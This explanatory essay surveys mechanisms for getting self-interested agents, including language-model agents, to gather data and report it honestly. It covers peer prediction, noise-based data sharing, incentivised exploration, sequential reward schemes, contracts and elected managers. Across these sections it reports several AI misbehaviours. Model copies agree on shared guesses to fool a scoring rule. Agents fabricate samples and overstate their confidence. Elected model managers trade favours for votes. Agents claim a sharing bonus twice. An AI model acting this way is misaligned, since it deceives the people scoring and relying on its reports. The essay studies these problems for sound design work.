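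Peer prediction pays for honest reports even if nobody learns the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed it for reviews of products and papers. Two agents observe the same thing independently, and the organiser uses the first agent's report to calculate how likely the second agent is to give each possible report. The first agent's score depends on how much probability this calculation gave to the second agent's report.

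Their numerical example also works for battery materials. Suppose a material is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good material passes a test 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A material that passes agent A's test then has a 71% chance of passing agent B's, compared with 54% for a material that fails A's test.

Paying A for agreeing with B would be a mistake. Even after seeing a fail, A would expect B to report a pass, so it would say "pass" too. Miller and colleagues instead pay A the logarithm of the probability that its report implies for B's report. If A saw a fail and reports it, its expected score is

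$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69.$$

If it lies and reports a pass, the organiser's calculation uses 71% and 29% instead, and A expects

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75.$$

So A does best by reporting the fail. All the scores are negative, but the organiser can add a constant to them without changing the incentives.

The organiser also has to make running the test worthwhile. The table gives the average scores before anyone knows the test results.

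| What the agents do | A's average score |
|---|---|
| A runs the test and reports honestly, as B does | −0.63 |
| A skips the test and says "pass", while B is honest | −0.66 |
| A skips the test and says "fail", while B is honest | −0.67 |
| Both skip the test and always say "pass" | −0.34 |

Running the test improves A's score by only 0.024. Miller and colleagues point out that the organiser can multiply all the scores by a large number until the effort is worthwhile. If a test costs 1, the multiplier has to be about 42, and A's payment for a single test then varies by about 38 depending on what B says. This makes the reward for each test very noisy, although the noise averages out over many tests. With three or more agents, the organiser can balance its budget by having each agent fund another agent's score that it can't influence.

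The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. If both agents always say "pass", they get a much better score than honest agents and do no work. This is an equilibrium, as is honest reporting, and selfish agents would prefer it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes this weakness and a more basic requirement, that one agent's observations must be statistically related to the other's. Otherwise, an agent can do no better than always give the same answer.

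A later fix uses several tasks. The organiser pays an agent for agreeing with a peer about the same material and subtracts a penalty for agreeing about different materials. Agents that always say "pass" agree in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. In the example, honest agents agree 62.5% of the time about the same material and 54.5% of the time about different materials, so they earn 0.08 on average. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended this approach to more than two possible answers. In that version, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than any strategy that skips the work.

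Under some such rules, agents can still earn as much as they would by reporting honestly if they all swap labels, for example by saying "fail" when they mean "pass". *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) prevents this in many federated-learning tasks. Under its rule, honest effort earns an agent the most as long as fewer than half of the participants deviate. Developers can also use peer prediction to train and evaluate models, as *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) does.

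None of these rules prevents copies of one language model from being rewarded for shared guesses. Two copies that skip the test and guess from memory will often make the same guess, and their guesses will vary from one material to another, so their agreement looks honest to the organiser. Peer prediction rewards whatever the agents have in common, whether that is the truth about the battery or something they learned in training.

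### Adding noise when an agent's data look different

Chen and colleagues designed a mechanism specifically for agents that estimate a mean together and might collect too little, invent samples, or both. It uses no money. For each agent, the organiser does the following:

1. It pools the other agents' submissions and picks a random subset, which the agent will receive unchanged. With m agents, the subset has σ/√(cm) samples, the number each agent is supposed to collect.
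2. It compares the mean of the agent's submission, $\bar{Y}_i$, with the mean of that subset, $\bar{Z}_i$.
3. It adds random noise to each of the remaining samples. The variance of the noise is $\eta_i^2 = \alpha^2(\bar{Y}_i - \bar{Z}_i)^2$, where α is a constant that the organiser calculates in advance.
4. It gives the agent the clean subset, the noisy samples and the value of $\eta_i^2$.

The agent then combines its own data with what it received, giving less weight to the noisier samples. If an agent takes only a few samples, or invents them, their mean will tend to be further from everyone else's, so it gets worse data back. Inventing more samples doesn't help, because the organiser judges a submission by how accurate it seems, not by its length.

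If every other agent collects σ/√(cm) samples and submits them honestly, an agent does best by doing the same. This is the number a planner would choose. Chen and colleagues also prove that every agent does better than it would alone, and that the group's total loss is at most twice the lowest possible.

The mechanism gets agents to gather the right amount of data but then degrades much of it with noise. With sixteen agents, each honest submission has 15 samples, and the means of two honest submissions typically differ by about 22 by chance. The resulting noise has, on average, about three and a half times the variance of the samples. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the battery example.

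| Agents | Loss per agent, free sharing | Loss per agent, with the mechanism | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| 5 | 72 | 83 | 54 |
| 16 | 64 | 53 | 30 |
| 100 | 61 | 23 | 12 |

In groups of up to four, the mechanism only pools the data, so it doesn't reduce free-riding among the four battery agents. With five agents, the noise does more harm than the free-riding it prevents would have done. The mechanism breaks even at about nine agents and helps a great deal in large groups, where free-riding is worst. But the first column assumes that everyone submits real data, so if agents are willing to cheat, it overstates how well free sharing works.

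If agents have to use the organiser's final estimate and can't make their own, Chen and colleagues' mechanism can bring the loss as close to the minimum as the organiser likes. This restriction could suit a service that deploys a finished model directly on each agent's device. It suits a shared report less well, because an agent can always combine the published figure with its own data.

The exact guarantee requires that the samples be independent draws from one normal distribution with a known variance, that every agent pay the same known price per sample, and that no agent have prior information about the mean. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other distributions with limited variance, though the guarantees are slightly weaker in small groups. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, a 2024 follow-up, covers agents whose costs differ. In *Incentivizing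 Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025), outside buyers fund the data collection through a broker.

Independence is the hardest assumption for AI agents to meet. If most of the battery agents use the same faulty simulation, their results will agree. An agent that puts in the effort to run a better simulation will get different results from the rest and receive noisier data in return.

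### Beyond averages

Comparing means also fails for other kinds of data. In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated agents with yes-or-no data and found that an agent could improve its score by adding fabricated answers when means were compared. Their method instead compares whole distributions. Roughly, the organiser picks a random data point from the other agents, uses the agent's submission to predict what share of the others' data lies below that point, and penalises the agent for the squared error.

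With this penalty, honest reporting is an equilibrium and an agent with more real data gets a better score. The exact version requires the organiser to have a good description of what everyone believed beforehand. A simpler version works without one, but an agent may gain slightly by lying. This gain shrinks as the datasets grow.

Clinton and colleagues tested the simpler version on real text. One agent had 500 real questions about articles and used a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B, to invent another 500. Its penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 of each, the penalty rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. The method also detected fake photographs of flowers.

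This is encouraging, but three older statistical tests, including a comparison of means, also penalised the fakes, so the experiment doesn't show that the new method is better at catching them. The fakes also came from small models, and a stronger model might imitate the real data much more closely. An agent that could imitate the data perfectly would already know the distribution and have little need for the pool. The harder case is an agent that can pass the test without knowing enough to help anyone.

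*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) also requires that agents with more valuable data receive better rewards. It values data using the Shapley value and related measures, which take a lot of computation when there are many agents.

### Getting agents to explore by controlling what they see

Payments and noisy data both reward agents for what they submit. Incentivised exploration instead relies on a planner that sees every result, tells each agent only what to try next, and designs its advice so that following it is in the agent's interest. Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work from the 2010s on recommendation systems. In the standard version, many agents arrive one after another, and each chooses once and cares only about its own reward.

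Suppose the agents can choose between two battery materials. Material A is worth 2 or 8 with equal probability, so it's worth 5 on average. Material B is worth 12 with probability one third and otherwise nothing, so it's worth 4 on average. One trial reveals a material's value. The first agent picks A because its average is higher.

If everybody can see that A turned out to be worth 8, nobody will try B, even though B might be worth 12. But suppose only the planner knows the result. It tells the second agent to try B whenever A was worth 2, and half the time when A was worth 8. An agent told to try B can't tell which case it is in, but there is a two-thirds chance that A was worth 2. A is therefore worth 4 on average, the same as B, so the agent has no reason to refuse.

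For the third agent, "Try B" may now mean that B has already proved to be worth 12. That possibility is attractive enough for the planner to send the third agent to B whenever nobody has tried it yet, so somebody has tested B by the third agent at the latest. With open results, there is a one in six chance that A is worth 8, B is worth 12 and nobody ever finds out.

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) generalises this trick by hiding one round of exploration among many rounds in which the planner recommends whatever looks best. The method mainly requires that, after enough trials of the option agents prefer at first, the other option has some chance of looking better. If A were worth either 5 or 8, B, with an average value of 4, would never look better than A. An agent told to try B would know the advice was against its interests, so the planner could never get B tested.

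Even when exploration is possible, it can be very slow. Simchowitz and Slivkins note that it can take arbitrarily many rounds before anyone tries the second option, depending on what the agents believe at the start. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020) studies how much performance a planner loses by having to keep its advice attractive. Simchowitz and Slivkins extended the method to tasks with many steps, and their planner eventually gets agents to explore every situation they can reach. But the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the size of the task, so the method is practical only for small tasks.

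The agents also have to trust the planner to follow its announced rule, know the rule and the starting probabilities, and follow advice when they are indifferent. The planner can avoid relying on the last condition by recommending B slightly less often. Most importantly, the agents must not know anything that the planner doesn't. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) shows that outside information undermines the usual approach. For example, an agent that privately knows A was worth 8 will ignore the advice to try B.

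That rules out the battery agents' open report, where everyone reads every result. The approach is more realistic for a service like cq, if many short-lived coding agents each ask for one fix and never see the full record. The service could occasionally recommend an untested fix among many proven ones. An agent that gets the untested fix does worse, on average, than if it could see the record, so its user might reasonably object to an experiment the service deliberately concealed.

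## Which remedies have been tested on language-model agents?

A language model might respond to a payment because its developers included the payment in its training reward, so that it learned whatever behaviour earned more. It might also respond to a prompt that describes the payment. Prompting is cheaper than training and can be used on models that somebody else trained. A battery company could tell its agent in one sentence that each new sample earns 0.75, but this won't change the agent's behaviour if the agent ignores it.

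### Do agents respond to payoffs in a prompt?

Some models respond very precisely, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Malenfant's test of paid searches, but models also respond to things that shouldn't matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same positive number changed how often models cooperated, even though it leaves the incentives unchanged. The changes often went in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. Claude and Gemini did the reverse when the numbers were larger. Battery agents might therefore treat a payment of 0.75 towards a price of 1 differently from a payment of 75 towards a price of 100.

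*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reported similar differences. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. With a Vietnamese prompt and payoffs cut to a tenth, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misread the task and sought large penalties instead of small ones. A designer would need to test a payment with the exact model, language and numbers the agents will use.

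Payments for honest reports raise the same problem. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested how different payment rules affect the confidence a model reports when its evidence and initial confidence are held fixed. Models exaggerated when the system selected the candidates with the highest reports. A scoring rule that rewards honesty, like Miller and colleagues' logarithmic payment, reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it. The remaining exaggeration may be a sensible response to mixed incentives, because an agent that benefits from being selected still has a reason to overstate its confidence.

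Training does not depend on how the model interprets a prompt, but the reward has to go to the right agents. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) trained pairs of reinforcement learners with separate rewards in a cooking game where neither chef could finish a dish alone. The average return fell by more than 65 points, to 0.4, when only the chef that completed an intermediate step got credit for it, instead of both chefs.

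### Rewarding agents that work in sequence

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, trained a team of language-model agents with a reward meant to eliminate free-riding. Their system is called MAC-SPGG, short for Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game. It works as follows:

1. The agents act in a fixed order, and each writes one contribution. An agent sees either the previous agent's work or all the earlier work.
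2. An evaluator gives agent i's contribution a score, $c_i$. The last agent's score, $C$, is the team's result.
3. The task fails if $C$ is below a threshold, $B$.
4. Each agent receives a reward and learns from it.

The reward is

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\cdot\mathbf{1}(C<B) + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C .$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the amount of resources the agent uses for its own work, measured for example in tokens. The next term is the agent's share of the team's result. $P$ is a penalty that every agent receives if the task fails, and the last term is a bonus that grows with both the agent's own score and the team's.

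The bonus differs between versions of the paper. The 2025 version of *Everyone Contributes!* bases the bonus on the agent's own score alone, but its proof multiplies that score by the previous agent's. The proof also treats the team's result as the sum of all the scores.

To illustrate the proof's version, suppose each of three agents can do careful work, with a score of 1, or careless work, with a score of 0.2. Each unit of score lowers its producer's payoff by 1 and raises every agent's payoff by 0.6. Careful work therefore takes an extra 0.8 from the agent that does it and returns only 0.48 to that agent, so a selfish agent would be careless. Now suppose each agent also receives a bonus of 1.5 times its own score times the previous agent's score, and every agent loses 0.5 if the three scores add up to less than 2.5.

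The way to solve this game is to start with the last agent:

- **Third agent.** If the second agent was careful, careful work raises the third agent's bonus by 1.2, which easily covers its loss of 0.32. If the second agent was careless, the bonus rises by only 0.24, so the third agent is careless too.
- **Second agent.** It knows that the third agent will match it. Even if the first agent was careless, careful work brings the second agent a bonus of 0.24 and another 0.48 from the third agent's better work. It is therefore careful in every case.
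- **First agent.** It has no predecessor and so gets no bonus, and the other two will be careful whatever it does. But if it is careless, the scores add up to 2.2 and it pays the penalty of 0.5. Avoiding that is worth the loss of 0.32.

So the only equilibrium without empty threats is for all three agents to work carefully. Without the penalty, the first agent would be careless and the other two careful. A numerical example by Liang and colleagues has a similar outcome, with contributions of 0.267, 1 and 1. The last two agents easily meet the threshold of 1 on their own, so the penalty gives the first agent no reason to do more.

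### What the theorem requires

The theorem assumes that every agent has some minimum positive score, because a language model always writes something, and that each improvement costs more than the last. If the agents are identical and $\ell'$ is the price of the last improvement up to the maximum score, it requires

$$\frac{\rho}{n} > \ell', \qquad \gamma > \frac{B}{c_{\min}}\left(\ell' B - \frac{\rho}{n}\right), \qquad P > \left(\ell' + \gamma\,\frac{c_{\max}}{B} + \frac{\rho}{n}\right)(c_{\max}-c_{\min}).$$

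The first condition is a serious weakness. It requires an agent's own share of an improvement to be worth more than what the agent gives up to make it. If the team's result is the sum of the scores, as in the proof, a selfish agent would then do its best without any bonus or penalty. There is no free-rider problem, just as there is none in a public-goods game where each contributed token returns more than one token to its owner. The example with careful and careless work does have a free-rider problem, because the agent gives up 1 for a share of 0.6, but the theorem doesn't cover this example because it fails the first condition.

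### Did the incentive improve the team?

Liang and colleagues tested teams made up of SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which acted in that order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no examples | 66 | 89 | 64.6 |
| Best single model, with worked examples | 70 | 92 | 72.6 |
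| Independent answers, then a majority vote | 71 | 84 | – |
| Debate | 66 | 86 | – |
| MAC-SPGG, previous contribution visible | 75 | 95 | 67.1 |
| MAC-SPGG, all earlier contributions visible | 69 | 93 | 73.8 |

The margins are small. The lead over majority voting is four questions on the 100-question MMLU test, and the lead over the best single model on HumanEval is two problems out of 164. On summarising, the task closest to the one used in training, the team that saw only the previous contribution scored 4.45 out of 5, below the 4.68 that Qwen scored alone. Liang and colleagues report that MAC-SPGG used fewer tokens per task than the other collaboration methods, but that count excludes training.

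The training also left the language models unchanged. According to the 2025 version, it taught a small controller for each agent to choose six settings, including the randomness and maximum length of the model's output. An agent could therefore learn to write more, but the training didn't optimize the underlying model for the group's success.

Three copies of Qwen, each seeing the previous copy's work, scored 94% on GSM8K with the MAC-SPGG mechanism and 77% without it. One copy working alone scored 89%, so 12 of the 17 points only bring the team up to the level of a single copy. The team without the mechanism must have had some problem other than a missing incentive, such as later agents adopting earlier mistakes. Liang and colleagues don't say whether that team kept the trained settings. A fairer comparison would use the same sequence and the same amount of training, but reward every agent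 only for the team's result. It would also measure whether each agent's effort rose, since better answers alone don't show that anyone had been free-riding.

The order of the agents mattered more than the incentive. When the agents could see all earlier work, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 61% with the smallest model last to 96% with Qwen last. Putting the most capable model last does not require an incentive.

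### Contracts, mediators and reputations

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on the same six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and didn't name the games. In the public-goods game, the experimenters multiplied three players' contributions by 1.5 and split the total equally, so each contributed point returned half a point to the player who gave it. The other three games were a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a pricing game in which each seller gains by undercutting the other.

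The researchers tested these arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners each round and see their records. A fuller version also shows how those partners' earlier partners behaved.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a program choose for it. The program might contribute for everybody if all three players delegate, and contribute nothing otherwise.
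- **Contracts.** The players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. In the public-goods game, a contributor gives up half a point, so contributing pays if each of the other two owes it more than a quarter of a point.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0% is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff when everybody does. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

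| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods | Public goods, after users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 10% | – |
| Reputation, partners' record only | 32% | 17% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 88% | 100% |

In theory, selfish players can sustain full cooperation under all these mechanisms, but universal defection is also an equilibrium. The differences in the table therefore come mostly from how well the models found the better outcome. Contracts require the least of the models. In the public-goods game, 94% of the contracts they proposed made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the other players did. Mediation fails if one player refuses to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often refused. Reputation did worst, partly because models cooperated less with partners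 that had just cooperated than with partners with no record.

The last column shows the most encouraging result. When Willis and colleagues let users copy one another with no such mechanism, selfish instructions spread in large groups. Here the same kind of pressure favoured cooperation, because models that handled contracts or delegation badly earned less.

Contracts can still be unfair. In the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have had under full cooperation. These figures varied a lot between runs, but a company might hesitate to let its agent sign such contracts unsupervised. The contracts also applied to contributions that software could count perfectly, whereas useless searches are hard to tell from useful ones. Even with a small bonus for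 sharing information, Yadav and colleagues had to cancel duplicate transfers to stop agents earning it twice for the same piece.

### Managers who can punish

A group can also give one member the power to punish. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, using a public-goods game with five agents, each instructed to maximise its own earnings. Every agent received 20 tokens a round and got back 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed. A manager saw what everyone had contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the punished agent or gave 3 to the rewarded one.

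An agent gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. A manager who spends five tokens on punishment takes 15 from the agent, so punishment alone can deter two such agents at once but not three. The manager pays for punishment out of its own earnings while the whole group benefits, so a selfish manager has a reason to free-ride by not punishing.

Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 went from contributing in 16% of cases to 100% once a manager could punish it. But the groups with managers could also talk, and talking alone raised Grok's rate to 95%. Qwen Plus contributed in 62% of cases when its group could talk but had no manager, and in 56–76% when it had both, depending on how the group chose its manager. The baselines are also unstable. With no manager and no communication, Gemini contributed in 96% of cases in one set of runs and 55.5% in another.

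Groups that mixed different models provide a cleaner test, because they could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixtures reached 99–100% cooperation. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen and 0.5 points lower in the one that didn't. A manager therefore seems most useful when the group contains an agent that keeps trying to defect. The measure is lenient because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation, so Claude scored 100% without a manager while contributing only half its tokens.

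The managers caused problems of their own. When the job paid 5 tokens a round, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes, compared with two when it was unpaid. Elections rarely replaced a manager. This happened in none of the 27 elections in groups whose members were all the same model, and in 4 of the 48 in mixed groups. Permanent managers got more cooperation than elected ones, but four competing companies would probably want a permanent manager to be an outsider.

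### Agreeing on a rule

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), ten agents fished in a shared lake without being told the payoffs, and had to learn from experience what overfishing would do. "Effort" in this game means fishing harder, so cooperating means making less effort, unlike in gathering information for a report, where it means making more.

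The prompts gave each agent an initial belief, such as preserving the lake or maximising its catch. Agents could punish one another, see how well some of their peers were doing, and vote each round on a rule written in ordinary language. The researchers removed the voting, the information about peers' success, or both, and measured how many rounds, up to 50, each group lasted before the fish ran out or an agent starved.

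| What the agents could do | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Neither learn from successful peers nor vote | 16.2 rounds |
| Learn from successful peers only | 17.6 rounds |
| Vote on a rule only | 27.1 rounds |

Voting helped much more than learning from successful peers, probably because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the lake is empty. Among groups that started with selfish beliefs, voting alone sometimes worked better than voting and learning combined. But the benefit depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other models averaged 32.3.

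A shared rule could help the chain-checking group that was stuck at 20 samples, because its agents lacked only a shared expectation. It would help the pooled-sampling group much less, because each agent there would gain by breaking the rule unless somebody enforced it.

### Designs that need no incentive

Giving each search to one named agent is sometimes simpler, and it solves the volunteer's dilemma without any payment. The risk is that nobody else steps in if that agent fails. In the example with four volunteers, nobody searched 16% of the time, so naming one agent is more reliable if that agent fails less than 16% of the time.

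The closest evidence from language models is about assigning roles rather than searches. Appointing a safety lead helped Jones's software teams, and a leader who ranked jobs by value helped Paliskara and colleagues' teams. Neither result shows that an agent with its own interests would do an assigned search thoroughly, so companies with separate agents would need to check the work.

Using a single agent removes free-riding if one owner pays for everything and receives the full benefit. It is also a strong baseline. In the main comparison, one copy of Qwen with worked examples came within three percentage points of MAC-SPGG's best score on GSM8K, without any extra training. The four battery companies would need a single agent that worked for all of them, like the contractor that took all 120 samples.

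Another option is to require each agent to make an independent attempt before seeing the others'. This should reduce conformity, and the GLM groups in Jha and colleagues' experiment with written skills did better when they didn't do all their copying early. But independence can hurt the group when some members are weak. In Liang and colleagues' tests, majority voting beat the best single model prompted without examples by five points on MMLU, but lost to that model by five on GSM8K, where the weaker models could outvote the stronger one.

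Hiding other agents' findings until everyone has submitted wouldn't stop free-riding, because selfish agents would still expect to receive them later. The organiser would also have to make access depend on genuine work.

The table matches remedies to the causes of low effort. Contracts have the strongest evidence, but it comes from games in which contributing took no real work.

| Cause of low effort | Remedy that fits | Remedy likely to disappoint |
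|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Contracts or subsidies for work that somebody can verify | A voted rule without enforcement |
| Diffusion of responsibility | A named owner for each search | A bonus for the whole team |
| Conformity | An independent attempt before sharing | Cheaper searches |
| Idleness learned in training | Credit for what each agent added | Payments described only in a prompt |
| Poor coordination | A shared rule, a leader or a single agent | Punishing low contributors |
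| Inability | A more capable model, especially in the final position | Any payment |
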